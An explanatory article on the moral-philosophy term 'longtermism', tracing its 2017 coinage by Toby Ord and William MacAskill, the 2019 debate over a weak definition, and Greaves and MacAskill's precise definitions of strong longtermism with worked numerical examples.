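# Longtermism: the origin of the word and its weak, strong and very strong definitions

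## How the word "longtermism" came into use

Longtermism is a view in moral philosophy about how much the long-run future should count in the choices people make now. In November 2021 the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill settled on an informal definition, according to which improving the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time". The word in this sense dates from 2017, when MacAskill and a few colleagues wanted a name for a position that some of them already held. People have since used it for claims of very different strength. Some mean that the long-run future is one of the things that matter most, others that it matters more than anything else, and others only that people count equally whenever they live. Someone can accept the third claim and reject the second, so people who disagree about "longtermism" may only be using the word differently.

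Longtermism developed within effective altruism, which Katie Steele (2022) describes in *Longtermism* as a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how individuals can best help the world. MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers, founded the movement. According to Crary (2023), a critic, it first focused on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms.

Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Steele's example is a choice between certainly helping a billion people today and taking a 1 per cent chance of helping a trillion people in the future. One per cent of a trillion is ten billion, so the gamble has ten times the expected value, although it has a 99 per cent chance of helping nobody. An ex ante judgement is based on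 the information available when the decision is made, so a gamble that fails may still have been the better choice ex ante.

Someone could grant that such a gamble is the better option and still deny that anyone has a duty to take it. Philosophers call claims about how good things are axiological and claims about what one ought to do deontic. The wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, uses the same two terms to sort versions of longtermism.

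### The idea before the word

The idea is much older than its name. Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that if a nuclear war killed everybody, the greatest loss would be the lives and achievements that could have come afterwards. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that total utilitarianism, the theory that ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill cite Bostrom's argument as a precedent for their own in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), along with a doctoral thesis that needed less restrictive assumptions.

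*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, defends a claim he called the Main Thesis. It holds that "from a global perspective, what matters most (in expectation)" is to do what we expect to be best for the "general trajectory" of our descendants over millions, billions and trillions of years. Beckstead argued that humanity may survive for an extremely long time, and that if it does, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He also argued that some things we could do now would shift the course of that future by a "not-ridiculously-small" amount, and he counted an expected improvement of one part in a million as enough. He concluded that, with so much at stake, such shifts matter more than anything else we could bring about.

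The qualifications narrow the claim considerably. Beckstead used "matters" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world, which makes the Main Thesis axiological. He set aside how much the present generation should have to sacrifice and how the far future weighs against special obligations or justice. "In expectation" means relative to our uncertainty. "From a global perspective" restricts the claim to priorities for the world as a whole, because the best thing for a particular person to do could easily be something else. "Descendants" includes any valuable successors, human or not. He also didn't think everyone should contemplate the year one million, just as a financial trader can do well without calculating the expected return on every trade. He did not claim to be very confident in the thesis, and thought only that most thoughtful people gave it less credence than they should.

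Nobody yet had a short name for this position. Muehlhauser's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) introduced it by quoting the Main Thesis. A month later, *How important are future generations?* (2013), by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised it as a claim about our impact on "the long-term direction of civilization". In a 2016 conference talk, *Making sense of long-term indirect effects*, Robert Wiblin spoke of the "long-term effects hypothesis", on which most of the value of our actions comes from their effects on people who do not yet exist, a group that includes children who will be born next year. 80,000 Hours also used "long-term value thesis", in an article that the website Madan reposted. These labels all name a proposition, and none readily gives an adjective or a noun for the people who hold the view.

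### Why "x-risk reduction" was the wrong label

In conversation, effective altruists usually resorted to phrases such as "people interested in x-risk reduction". "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which Bostrom defines as a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A stable worldwide tyranny could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

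MacAskill later listed his objections to the phrase. It was cumbersome and full of jargon. It was also a double negative, the reduction of a bad thing, while the people in question cared about something positive, making the long-run future go well. Outsiders tended to take "existential risk" to mean extinction risk, which is only part of it. A better-worded phrase for the same thing might have fixed these problems. His other two reasons are more fundamental, because they show that a person can care about reducing existential risk without caring about the long run, or the reverse.

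Someone can work on pandemics to reduce existential risk without caring about the distant future. If the chance of extinction this century is high and we can do a lot about it, then reducing it is well worth the effort for the sake of people already alive. As a rough illustration, in a world of eight billion people, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone saves eight million lives in expectation, not counting future people.

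Conversely, someone can care a great deal about the long run and work on something other than existential risk. Existential catastrophes are by definition drastic, and smaller changes to the future could also be worth pursuing. MacAskill's examples were changing people's values and changing political institutions, such as the design of a world government, before some event locks them in. He also mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks faster economic and technological progress is one of the best ways to improve the long-run future.

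Beckstead had already drawn a distinction that allows for this second case. He separated benefits that merely speed up development from trajectory changes, which alter its course, and he counted averting an existential catastrophe as only the extreme example of a trajectory change. The framing of the US Constitution was a more modest example, in which a particular set of men wrote a document that could easily have been different and is now hard to amend. Beckstead still found existential risk potentially the most attractive target, because one can work on it while knowing very little about the far future. But that is an empirical judgement about means, and it should not be built into the name for the whole outlook.

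### September and October 2017

Finding a better word took on some urgency because Ord was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. He and a fellow philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, started leading discussions about possible terms. In October 2017 MacAskill proposed "longtermism", defining it as the claim that effects on the very long-run future are "the most important determinant of the value of our actions today". He wanted a word that was compatible with any empirical view about how best to improve that future, and that would convey the general sentiment at first hearing, as "environmentalism" and "cosmopolitanism" do.

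MacAskill's own account omits an earlier use of the word. On 6 September 2017, a month before the date he gives, 80,000 Hours published a long podcast interview with Ord. In the transcript, Ord refers to "what I call longtermism" (Wiblin 2017, *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*). When Wiblin asked whether that was now the name for the school of thought, Ord replied, "That's the word I'm using". The exchange has its own entry in the episode outline, at 36 minutes, titled "What is this school of thought called?"

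Ord also objected to "far future" and "distant future", which some effective altruists had tried. These terms make clear that the concern extends beyond the next century or two, but he thought they suggest a preoccupation with a possibly small group of people a million years from now, to the neglect of everyone in between. He wanted to be impartial between all generations. Wiblin had also heard "preservationism", and thought "conservationism" might have worked if environmentalists were not already using it. Ord agreed that the best terminology was still an open question.

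In September, Ord defined longtermism as just the "very natural view" that people count equally whenever they live, and he thought most people would agree with it. To get from this premise to the great importance of existential risk, he added a separate factual claim, that some present actions can lock in an outcome from which later people could never recover. MacAskill's October definition includes the factual claim. Someone who thinks that people in the year 3000 matter exactly as much as we do, but that nothing we do now will predictably affect them, is therefore a longtermist on Ord's definition but not on MacAskill's first definition, assessed by what we can foresee. A few minutes after giving his narrow definition, Ord also recommended the word as a name for a "wider set of ideas" about thinking in the long term, so the word has been ambiguous since it first appeared in public.

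Later writers disagree about who to credit for the word. Steele names only MacAskill, while Crary says that Ord and MacAskill started using it together, for a view held by a conspicuous subset of effective altruists. Crary's account fits the record better, because Ord was using the word in public before October and was one of the two people running the discussions that led to the proposal. The October definition is MacAskill's. It is probably impossible to find out who first said the word.

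According to Steele, MacAskill coined the word in 2017 for the idea that making the long-run future better is "a key moral priority of our time". That definition, however, dates from several years after the coinage. The earlier one was stronger, with "the most important determinant" in place of "a key moral priority". A health minister who thinks that every government should set aside money and staff for the interests of future generations, but that relieving present poverty is even more important, can accept the later definition but must reject the earlier one. MacAskill's definitions thus became weaker over time, whereas Steele's account suggests that longtermism began as a moderate thesis and that the stronger versions came afterwards.

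### The older "long-termism"

Investors and company boards already used the word to mean the opposite of short-termism, the habit of managing for the next quarter's earnings. Dictionary.com dates the first record of *long-termism* to 1985–90 and reproduces a definition from the Collins dictionary, "the tendency to focus attention on long-term gains". When MacAskill called longtermism a new term in 2019, a reader objected that a Google Scholar search returned pages of results on investment and corporate governance and nothing from effective altruism. Another reader answered that the word was old but its use for a school of moral philosophy was recent, which seems right. The first reader suggested that "ultralongtermist" would better convey the timescales MacAskill had in mind.

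The older word was already in use outside business. In *Long-termism*, an essay for the *King's Review*, Rafaty (2015) took a definition from the 2010 *Oxford Dictionary of English*, about making decisions with a view to long-term objectives or consequences, and applied it to politics and future generations. He described the Iroquois practice of considering the seventh generation to come and mentioned the Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction. He asked whether people wanted to plan for decades, centuries or millennia, and on whose behalf. He suggested that national debt might call for thinking 150 years ahead, and the storage of nuclear waste for tens of thousands. These subjects are close to those of longtermism in 2017. But Rafaty treated long-termism as a practice that a government can follow to a greater or lesser degree, and worried that too much of it could be debilitating,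 whereas MacAskill's longtermism is a thesis about value that can be true or false. A pension fund that plans forty years ahead purely for profit is long-termist in the older sense without taking a position on MacAskill's thesis.

MacAskill wanted to drop the hyphen. He argued that both spellings are grammatical and that the shorter is better where nothing is lost. Hyphens tend to disappear anyway as words become familiar, as in "to-day" and "e-mail", and in 2007 the *Shorter Oxford English Dictionary* removed them from 16,000 entries. He added that "long-termism" could be misread, on the pattern of "anarcho-capitalism", as the long variety of "termism". The only drawback he could find was that "shorttermism" looks odd, but English speakers have got used to "bookkeeping". The reader who had searched Google Scholar unintentionally gave what may be a better argument. An ordinary Google search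 for the hyphenated form returned mostly business pages, while one for the unhyphenated form put effective altruism on the first page, so the spelling was already helping to distinguish the two senses, though it has never done so reliably. 80,000 Hours hyphenated the word in its own notes to the Ord interview, and Wiktionary's entry for *long-termism* includes a *Financial Times* example from November 2023 that hyphenates the name of the philosophical view.

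The new sense spread quickly within the movement. Effective Altruism's *EA Newsletter February 7, 2018* (2018) reported that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, planned to divide its resources between "long-termist and near-termist" worldviews. A funder can split its budget this way without deciding that long-run effects matter most, so the adjective already had a looser meaning than the October definition allowed. By 2019 Ben Kuhn, a blogger in the movement, had observed that people were using "longtermism" for a mishmash of views. MacAskill agreed, and in July of that year he proposed standardising the term before its usage became fixed, and giving the unqualified word a weaker meaning than the one he had first chosen.

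## The 2019 proposal and the weak definition

In *'Longtermism'* (2019), a post on the EA Forum, MacAskill distinguished three views that had all been called longtermism. He proposed using "longtermism" for the mildest, that we should be particularly concerned that the long-run future goes well. Strong longtermism says that long-run outcomes are what we should be most concerned about, and very strong longtermism says that they are of overwhelming importance. His October 2017 definition had expressed the strong view, so the 2019 post gave the unmodified word a weaker meaning than the one he had coined it for.

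His main reason was public appeal. He guessed that most people, including policymakers and business leaders, would find the weak view intuitive, whereas even defenders of the strong view admit that theirs is not. He also thought the weak view would achieve most of what he wanted. If the public came to see the long-run future as one important priority and acted accordingly, it would matter little that they didn't put it first. Neither reason concerns whether strong longtermism is true, and MacAskill was writing a paper with Greaves defending it at the time. He was also planning a book for a wide audience. In an "ask me anything" thread that August, he said he hoped to argue for future generations as *Animal Liberation*, Peter Singer's 1975 book, had argued for animals.

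MacAskill also pointed to other movements. Environmentalists claim that protecting the environment is important, and feminists that upholding women's rights is, without claiming that either always comes first. The philosophies he could think of that do name a single most important thing were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, which he did not want to emulate. A commenter suggested utilitarianism, consequentialism and Christianity instead. Christianity is a serious counterexample, since on a natural reading it puts following God above everything else, and it has billions of adherents. Utilitarianism and consequentialism instead support MacAskill's case, because few people outside philosophy have adopted them.

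### Three candidates for the weak sense

Ord suggested leaving "longtermism" almost undefined, as a name for a philosophy "especially concerned with improving the long-term future". MacAskill called this the "no definition" approach. The word could then adapt to future circumstances, as "environmentalism" and "liberalism" perhaps have. But MacAskill worried that people would use it for the strong or very strong view. Many people still equated effective altruism with utilitarianism. And "liberal" means a social progressive in the United States but a supporter of free markets in Britain.

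Stefan Schubert, a commenter, pointed out that Ord's sentence is a definition, though a very broad one, so movements that never agreed on any definition are poor evidence against it. However, "especially concerned" is compatible with almost any degree of concern, including the strong view's. Ord kept the phrase in *The Precipice* (2020), where he describes an ethic "especially concerned with the impacts of our actions upon the longterm future". The Centre for Effective Altruism reproduces the passage on its page about longtermism.

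MacAskill preferred a minimal definition with three clauses:

1. People who live at future times matter just as much, morally, as people alive today.
2. Society currently privileges the living over those who will live later.
3. We should act to correct this, and help ensure that the long-run future goes well.

He was not at all confident about the wording, and thought that people could quietly drop it if it proved unhelpful.

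Greaves suggested a definition about value alone, which MacAskill worded as the view that the intrinsic value of an outcome, its value apart from anything it leads to, is the same no matter when it occurs. People who agreed on it could then argue about whether anyone can affect the long run. MacAskill found it too broad because he wanted the word to lead more people to act, and someone could accept Greaves's definition and see no reason to do anything. Holly Elmore, another commenter, already called this view "temporal cosmopolitanism" and wanted to keep it distinct from the view that we should try to affect the long-run future. Her name fits well because a cosmopolitan thinks that people count equally wherever they live, but can still doubt that foreign aid works.

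The three candidates classify people differently:

| Is this person a longtermist? | Ord's broad definition | Minimal definition | Greaves's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to help future people, but gives them half the weight of present people | Yes | No | No |
| Discounts future wellbeing by 1.5% a year | Only if "long-term" means a century or two | No | No |
| Gives equal weight, but thinks nobody can influence the far future | Probably not | No | Yes |
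| Gives equal weight and wants to act, but thinks society already strikes the right balance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts only people who will exist whatever we do | Probably not | No | Yes |

### Do future people matter just as much?

The equal-weight clause drew objections that MacAskill had not expected. Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk, was unsure whether he accepted it. He had some sympathy with the view that people near us in space or time matter more, and proposed "matter morally" instead. A commenter called Larks had met people, even at effective altruism events, who seemed to give future generations no value at all. Larks would have counted anyone who cared about the indefinite future as a longtermist, even if they discounted it modestly.

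Denkenberger, another commenter, thought equal weight was infeasible in practice and gave the example of asteroid and comet impacts. Concern for the present generation in a single country justifies work on emergency foods, and concern for everyone alive today justifies detecting and deflecting asteroids. Concern for hundreds of future generations would also justify storing food and detecting comets, at a cost of many trillions of dollars, and looking further ahead would require still more.

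MacAskill replied with a more exact statement of the clause. If the members of any population were moved around in time, and each person's wellbeing stayed the same, the world would be exactly as good as before. For example, if Anna lives now with a wellbeing of 80 and Ben lives 500 years from now with a wellbeing of 40, swapping their dates would make the world neither better nor worse. MacAskill would define the moral irrelevance of race and gender in the same way, by comparing two worlds that differ only in people's race or gender.

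This permutation test compares how good worlds are, so it leaves room for special duties and personal freedom. A father can regard everyone as equally valuable and still save his own child rather than two strangers. Someone can spend ten dollars on a film while believing that the money would do more good if spent on bednets. Denkenberger agreed that this largely met his concern. The test also seems compatible with Harry Lloyd's view, defended in a working paper, that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save. Lloyd compares this effect to special obligations, which MacAskill explicitly allowed. But a reader who saw only the clause itself, with its phrase "just as much, morally", would probably take it to exclude Lloyd's view.

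The test does exclude pure time preference. MacAskill wrote that economists typically assume a rate of about 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit *t* years away counts for 1/1.015^*t* of what it would count for today, which is 1/4.4 after a century and about 1/1,700 after 500 years. Total discounted wellbeing is then 80 + 40/1,700, or just over 80, in the world where Anna lives first, and just over 40 in the world where Ben does. If population and wellbeing stay constant, all the years after the 500th together count for (1/1,700) ÷ 0.015, or about 0.04, of a present year, which is about two weeks.

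An economist who discounts like this can truthfully say that people a billion years from now matter. A definition requiring only that future people "matter morally" would therefore count her as a longtermist, although in practice she would ignore anything more than a few centuries away. MacAskill wanted even a minimal definition to exclude her, and he could not find a non-arbitrary stopping point between her view and his.

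If the discount compounds every year, there probably is no such point. At 0.001 per cent a year, people 500 years away lose only half a per cent of their weight, but people a million years away keep only 1/22,000 of theirs. A view can also fall short of equality without a discount that grows over time. Someone might, for example, give all distant people half weight, however far away they are. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought "just as much" was stronger than necessary and "nonzero" was too weak. He suggested a word like "significant", which would exclude the economist without naming a rate. That word is vague, but the phrase "help ensure that the long-run future goes well" is vague too.

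Wei Dai also suggested that some discounting may turn out to be the best solution to the problems of infinite ethics, which arise in comparing outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value. MacAskill thought this was the strongest case for allowing discounting. The kind Wei Dai had in mind would weight the present and a billion years from now almost equally, so a definition that ruled it out would exclude people who agree with longtermists on nearly every practical question.

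### The survey

MacAskill said the evidence most likely to persuade him to weaken the clause would be evidence that a weaker version would attract many more people. He doubted that it would, because of a survey he had run with Aron Vallinder. The published results cover 403 college-educated Americans, recruited through the online service Positly, who rated the statement "People in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today" from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). The mean rating was 5.79.

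Before answering, though, respondents had read a passage arguing for that claim. It described distant generations as no less important than the present one and compared them to people on the other side of the planet. The result shows that people accept the idea just after hearing the case for it, which is weaker evidence of what the public already thinks. Respondents were also less enthusiastic when there was a cost. For a tax rise of five percentage points that would benefit only future generations, the mean was 4.25, barely above the midpoint.

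David Moss objected to the wording of the statement. He argued that people don't like to be seen denying that some people matter as much as others, and that they tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, particularly on subjects they have never considered. MacAskill accepted that this would inflate the figure, but replied that the relevant question for a definition is whether people endorse the statement.

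*Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, by the charity research group SoGive, reports a study with Rethink Priorities that also tested the opposite claim, that we should morally prioritise people in need now. The 502 British participants gave this claim a mean rating of 5.02 out of 7, compared with 4.63 for the claim that future generations are equal in moral importance. The two claims are consistent if the priority comes from something like a special relationship, but the participants' choices suggest that many did not hold the belief in equality very firmly. Asked whether it was morally better to save one person today or one person 500 years from now, 240 chose the person today and only 18 chose the future person. A nationally representative sample of 500 also agreed more with prioritising the present than with equality.

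Of those 240, 87 still thought it better to save 1,000 future people, or in a few cases a million, than one person today. They care about the distant future but don't value future people as much as present people, so a weaker clause would include them. By MacAskill's own standard, this is a good argument for weakening the clause.

### A thesis that could expire

Once society gives the long-run future the weight it deserves, MacAskill's clause about society's bias becomes false, and so does longtermism. MacAskill acknowledged this odd consequence in his post and welcomed it. If society went too far and neglected the living, he wrote, we would want to promote "shorttermism" instead.

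Cotton-Barratt was uneasy about putting a fact about present society into the definition. He wanted to be able to describe a longtermist society, in which essentially everyone supports longtermism. On the minimal definition, longtermism would be false in that society, and its members could be longtermists only about 2019. He thought the problem arose because "longtermism" does not sound like the name of a problem. MacAskill's own comparisons support him, since environmentalism would not become false in a country where environmentalists had achieved clean rivers and well-kept forests.

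Bridget Williams noticed that the clause might not describe a fault. People alive now can affect everyone who comes later, which gives them some extra instrumental value, so a society could be right to favour them a little. She thought the claim would in that case need to be that society *over*-privileges them.

Another commenter complained that the definition left out the main reason for caring so much about the long term, which is the number of people who could live in it. Someone who expected humanity to die out in three centuries could still accept all three of MacAskill's clauses. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, if humanity stays at its current size and lasts a million years, as a typical mammalian species does, future people will outnumber us ten thousand to one.

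### Equal value without a reason to act

Elmore agreed that it is morally arbitrary when someone lives, but she did not call herself a longtermist. Her only reason was tractability, as she doubted that our efforts could make much difference. The minimal definition excludes her because it includes a call to action, and nobody can have a duty to improve something they cannot affect. MacAskill intended this, but Michael Wiebe thought it begged the question to assume that money does the most good when it targets the long term. Wiebe would have defined longtermism as maximising social welfare with no pure time preference, and let evidence settle where money does the most good. That definition would include Elmore, but it would also require longtermists to be maximisers, and MacAskill had just allowed for people who put their own children first. Survey designers have since found it useful to separate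 Elmore's doubt from a preference for the present. Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary* has one scale for caring more about people alive now and another for thinking that we can do little about the distant future.

Michael Plant raised a more technical case. Strict necessitarians hold that the only people who matter are those who will exist whatever we do. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so the existence of almost everyone born centuries from now depends on what we do. In practice, strict necessitarians therefore count only present people. But they don't discount for time as such, so they count as longtermists on Greaves's suggestion.

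MacAskill conceded that this was also a problem for his equal-weight clause, given how he had explained it. Read literally, the clause excludes necessitarians, but they can pass the permutation test because it only compares worlds with the same population. He considered adding the no-difference view, on which it makes no moral difference whether a choice leaves the same future people worse off or brings worse-off people into existence in place of others. Adding it would have made the definition much more philosophically demanding. He also wondered whether necessitarians would deny that society privileges the living. Plant replied that they would accept this but reject the call to action, so the minimal definition excludes them after all. Plant was sympathetic to necessitarianism and wanted it excluded, because he thought it was the most defensible view about future populations that rejects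 longtermism.

Siebe Rozendal asked for the definition to cover the welfare of future people without implying that creating a happy person benefits that person. Larks doubted that the two ideas could be separated so easily. Sam might have a wellbeing of 20, never exist, or have a wellbeing of 30. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people is indifferent between Sam's nonexistence and either life, but must still prefer 30 to 20, which looks inconsistent. Plant answered that existence and nonexistence cannot be compared in value, so there is no inconsistency. The permutation test does not resolve this dispute, and a definition meant for wide use should be neutral on it.

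### "A key moral priority of our time"

In November 2021, after "many discussions", MacAskill added an informal definition to the top of the post, describing longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". He used the same wording in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Changing "a" to "the" gives the definition of strong longtermism.

The new definition drops both equal weight and society's bias, and keeps only the call to action. Equality is now part of the arguments for longtermism, often in a weaker form than in 2019. The book opens with "Future people count" (quoted in Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*). The summary of a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (2022), says only that future people deserve "some degree of moral consideration". In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt's standard case for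 longtermism allows the rate of pure time preference to be small rather than zero. Belfield and Cotton-Barratt had asked for something much like this.

The definition still excludes Elmore, because influencing the future can hardly be a priority if it is impossible. The economist's position is less clear, because the definition sets no length for the long term. In 2019 MacAskill had listed this among the likely confusions, along with whether someone who works on climate change, or looks only a hundred years ahead, counts as a longtermist. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, a benefit a century away keeps nearly a quarter of its weight, so the economist could well regard a stable climate in the 2120s as a key priority. The definition excludes her only if "longterm" means many centuries.

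"A key priority" is vague too. A government with three key priorities and a government with thirty could both adopt the definition, and it doesn't specify how much either should spend. This is partly why later critics have found the weak sense too easy to accept. It is also unclear whose priority is meant. Cotton-Barratt had distinguished a principle for personal decisions from a political position about what society should do, and the 2021 wording fits both.

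The words "of our time" also reintroduce part of the problem with the clause about society. If a priority is just something very important, longtermism stays true in a society that already looks after its distant descendants. But if a priority is where the next hour or dollar should go, longtermism may stop being true once enough other people have acted on it.

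## Strong and very strong longtermism stated precisely

MacAskill found strong longtermism surprisingly difficult to define precisely. In his 2019 post, he slightly reworded the October 2017 definition, so that an action's effects on the very long-term future became the "primary determinant" of its value. He thought this was good enough for general use, although it has a technical flaw.

Suppose action A would produce 1,000 units of value in the far future and 5 in the near future, while action B would produce 1,000 and 10. At least 99 per cent of the value of each action lies in the far future, so both fit the definition. But B is better than A only because of its near-future effects. If most choices were like this, people should spend their time working out how to improve the short run, and MacAskill said that this was not the spirit of longtermism. A useful definition therefore has to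 be based on the difference in value between options rather than the total value of each.

The first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which he and Greaves released in September 2019, compares actions in this way. Let ΔS be the average yearly difference between two actions' expected value over the first *t* years, and ΔL the average yearly difference from then until some final date *T*. The overall difference between the actions is

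*t* · ΔS + (*T* − *t*) · ΔL

For A and B, ΔL is zero, so the whole difference comes from the near future. Otherwise, even a tiny ΔL can decide the comparison. A 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts a billion years adds ten million years, or 100,000 centuries, to its expected duration. With *t* set at one century, the far-future difference outweighs the near-future difference as long as ΔL is more than about 1/100,000 of ΔS.

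### The 2019 definitions

In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill defined axiological strong longtermism as the claim that, in a wide class of decision situations, the best option ex ante belongs to the fairly small subset of options with the best ex ante effects on the very long-run future. Deontic strong longtermism is the same claim about the option one ought to choose.

The words "fairly small" deal with MacAskill's problem. If A and B are the only options, both are best for the far future, so looking at the far future doesn't narrow the choice. If there are 200 options and the best one is among the five that are best for the far future, it narrows the choice a great deal. The wording is still awkward, because whether a subset is small depends on how one counts options. If a government counted one asteroid programme as a hundred options by listing a hundred possible start dates, the subset would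 no longer be small.

In *Staking Our Future*, a reply to the 2019 paper, Mogensen leaves out the subset and takes the thesis to be that the best option is the one with the best prospects after the cut-off date. This is a stronger claim. Suppose a telescope would produce 500 units in the far future and 1 in the near future, and a vaccine would produce 495 and 20. The vaccine is better overall, by 515 to 501, although the telescope is slightly better for the far future. This would be a counterexample to Mogensen's wording but not to the original.

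The cut-off *t* is a surprisingly long time from now, given as 100 or even 1,000 years in the 2019 paper. In his post MacAskill used 1,000 years and gave the rule that *t* should be the smallest value such that any larger one would make little difference to our priorities. Suppose a government would put flood defences first with a cut-off of 30 years, but pandemic prevention first with a cut-off of 100, 300 or 1,000 years. Then the cut-off need not be later than 100 years. The rule can't be taken quite literally, because a cut-off after the last sentient being has died would change every priority, since no action has effects that matter after that. Within reasonable limits, though, the rule ensures that the exact date has little effect on our priorities. By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill were suggesting 100 years.

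### "Little more than tie-breakers"

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* explained its definitions in 2019 by saying that we can often, in the first instance, "simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". In 2020 one critic read this as permission to treat other people however we like for the next thousand years, as long as we don't think we are adding to existential risk. In June 2026, Hendrycks quoted the remark in *Eigenism* as an example of letting the number of future people "entirely dominate our moral calculus". He argues that our concern for others should depend on how much of our own identity they carry. Because this fades over the generations, he says, nobody has to treat the flourishing of people alive today as a mere tie-breaker.

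The remark goes further than the definition. A literal tie-breaker counts only when everything else is equal, but the vaccine's 19 extra units in the near future outweighed the telescope's 5 in the far future. The critic also ignores the phrase "in the first instance", and a claim about which option is best does not by itself justify mistreating anyone. But the critics are right that the method is drastic. Someone who followed it would discard every project with modest far-future effects before checking how many people it would help now.

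The 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* drops the mention of tie-breakers but keeps the advice that, where the thesis holds, someone looking for a near-best option can start by "focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects". Greaves and MacAskill add that they do not consider the available near-future benefits small in any absolute sense, only many times smaller than the far-future ones. Hendrycks quotes the 2019 paper accurately, but Greaves and MacAskill no longer put their view that way.

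### The 2021 definition

The 2021 definition covers only "the most important decision situations facing agents today". It has two clauses, which need names:

- The selection clause: every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future.
- The size clause: every option that is near-best overall brings much larger benefits after the cut-off than before it.

An option is "near-best" if its benefit is close, in proportion, to the largest available benefit. Because this definition compares value instead of counting options, listing the same option separately for each of a hundred start dates doesn't affect which options are near-best. A benefit is an improvement on a status quo, which Greaves and MacAskill take to be a situation where the agent wastes the money or time.

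This baseline matters in MacAskill's example. If the 1,000 far-future units come about even when the agent wastes the money, neither A nor B brings any far-future benefit, and the size clause fails. If the units depend on doing A or B, both clauses hold. That seems right, because choosing A over B loses only 5 units, while wasting the money loses 1,010.

For a fuller example, let "near-best" mean within 10 per cent of the maximum, and suppose a foundation has three options:

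| Option | Near-future benefit | Far-future benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Risk reduction | 1 | 500 | 501 |
| Mixed plan | 9 | 460 | 469 |

The largest total is 501, so an option needs about 451 to be near-best overall. Only risk reduction and the mixed plan reach that threshold. Both also reach the 450 needed to be near-best for the far future, so the selection clause holds. The far-future benefit is 500 times the near-future benefit for risk reduction and about 51 times for the mixed plan, so the size clause holds too.

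If we add a new technology that would bring 500 units in the near future and 500 in the far future, its total of 1,000 makes it the only option that is near-best overall. No option does more for the far future, so the selection clause still holds. The size clause fails because the technology's near-future and far-future benefits are equal. The technology and risk reduction tie on far-future benefit, and near-future effects break the tie, but the difference in those effects is 499 units.

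Greaves and MacAskill argue for a simpler condition, the benefit ratio, instead of going through every option like this. It requires the largest far-future benefit that anyone can get without net near-future harm to be many times the largest near-future benefit. In the table this ratio is 500 to 10, or 50. The clauses follow from this condition. The best option must be worth at least 500 in total, so an option within 10 per cent of the best must be worth at least 450. At most 10 units can come from the near future. Every near-best option therefore brings at least 440 far-future units, which is 88 per cent of the maximum and at least 44 times its own near-future benefit. In general, for a ratio *n* and a margin ε, near-best options bring at least 1 − ε − 1/*n* of the largest far-future benefit, and at least (1 − ε)*n* − 1 times as much far-future as near-future benefit. A ratio of 10 and a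 margin of 10 per cent give 80 per cent and 8 times.

Without the condition about near-future harm, the selection clause can fail. Suppose the foundation could also pay for a project that does 600 units of harm now and 1,000 units of good later. Its total of 400 is not near-best, but it doubles the largest far-future benefit. Risk reduction and the mixed plan are then no longer near-best for the far future, so the selection clause is false. The proof therefore excludes all options that do net harm in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill call this restriction innocuous for their argument, and it probably is for a funder choosing among charities. Still, the selection clause need not be true of a full list of options.

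### Which decisions the thesis covers

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the 2021 thesis holds for a society deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause, for an individual making the same decision, and for an individual choosing a career. They count these as the most important situations because so much of the wellbeing of present and future beings depends on them. A large influence on the far future therefore helps a situation qualify as most important, which makes the thesis easier to satisfy than the phrase "most important" suggests.

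The 2019 thesis was more ambitious. To show that it could apply within a single cause, Greaves and MacAskill described a funder, Sophie, who compares deworming programmes in two countries. One programme treats more children per dollar, but the other country's economy is growing faster, so the gains there compound and may eventually be larger. They conceded that this takes decades, not millennia, so the example shows only that longer-term effects can reverse a ranking. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley claim that far-future impact matters most "in many situations", which is closer to the scope of the 2019 thesis.

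The paper's one-line summary has changed less. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quote a 2023 version in which far-future impact is "the most important feature of our actions today", exactly as in 2021. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), whose editors, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, define longtermism in the weak sense. Greaves and Tarsney's chapter in the same book, however, uses "longtermism" without a modifier for the strong view.

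### Two ways for the 2019 thesis to be true

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, keeps the 2019 definition because it doesn't limit longtermism's scope in advance, and points out that it can hold for two different reasons. The far-future effects of the best option may be so large that they outweigh everything else. Or the best option for the near future may also be nearly the best for the far future, as some people think is true of promoting economic growth. Someone who accepted the 2019 thesis only for the second reason could still choose projects by their near-future effects.

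Thorstad therefore defines a narrower claim, swamping axiological strong longtermism. A swamping option is one whose expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects, good or bad, of any available option. The claim is true of a decision if the best option is a swamping option and is near-best for the long term. Among the foundation's original three options, risk reduction is a swamping option, since its expected long-term benefit of 500 is larger than the largest expected short-term effect, 10. The new technology is not a swamping option, although it is the best option once it is available and satisfies the 2019 thesis. Thorstad thinks the swamping claim may have been true when the United States Congress decided in the 1990s to fund the Space Guard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids, but he doubts that it is true of most decisions.

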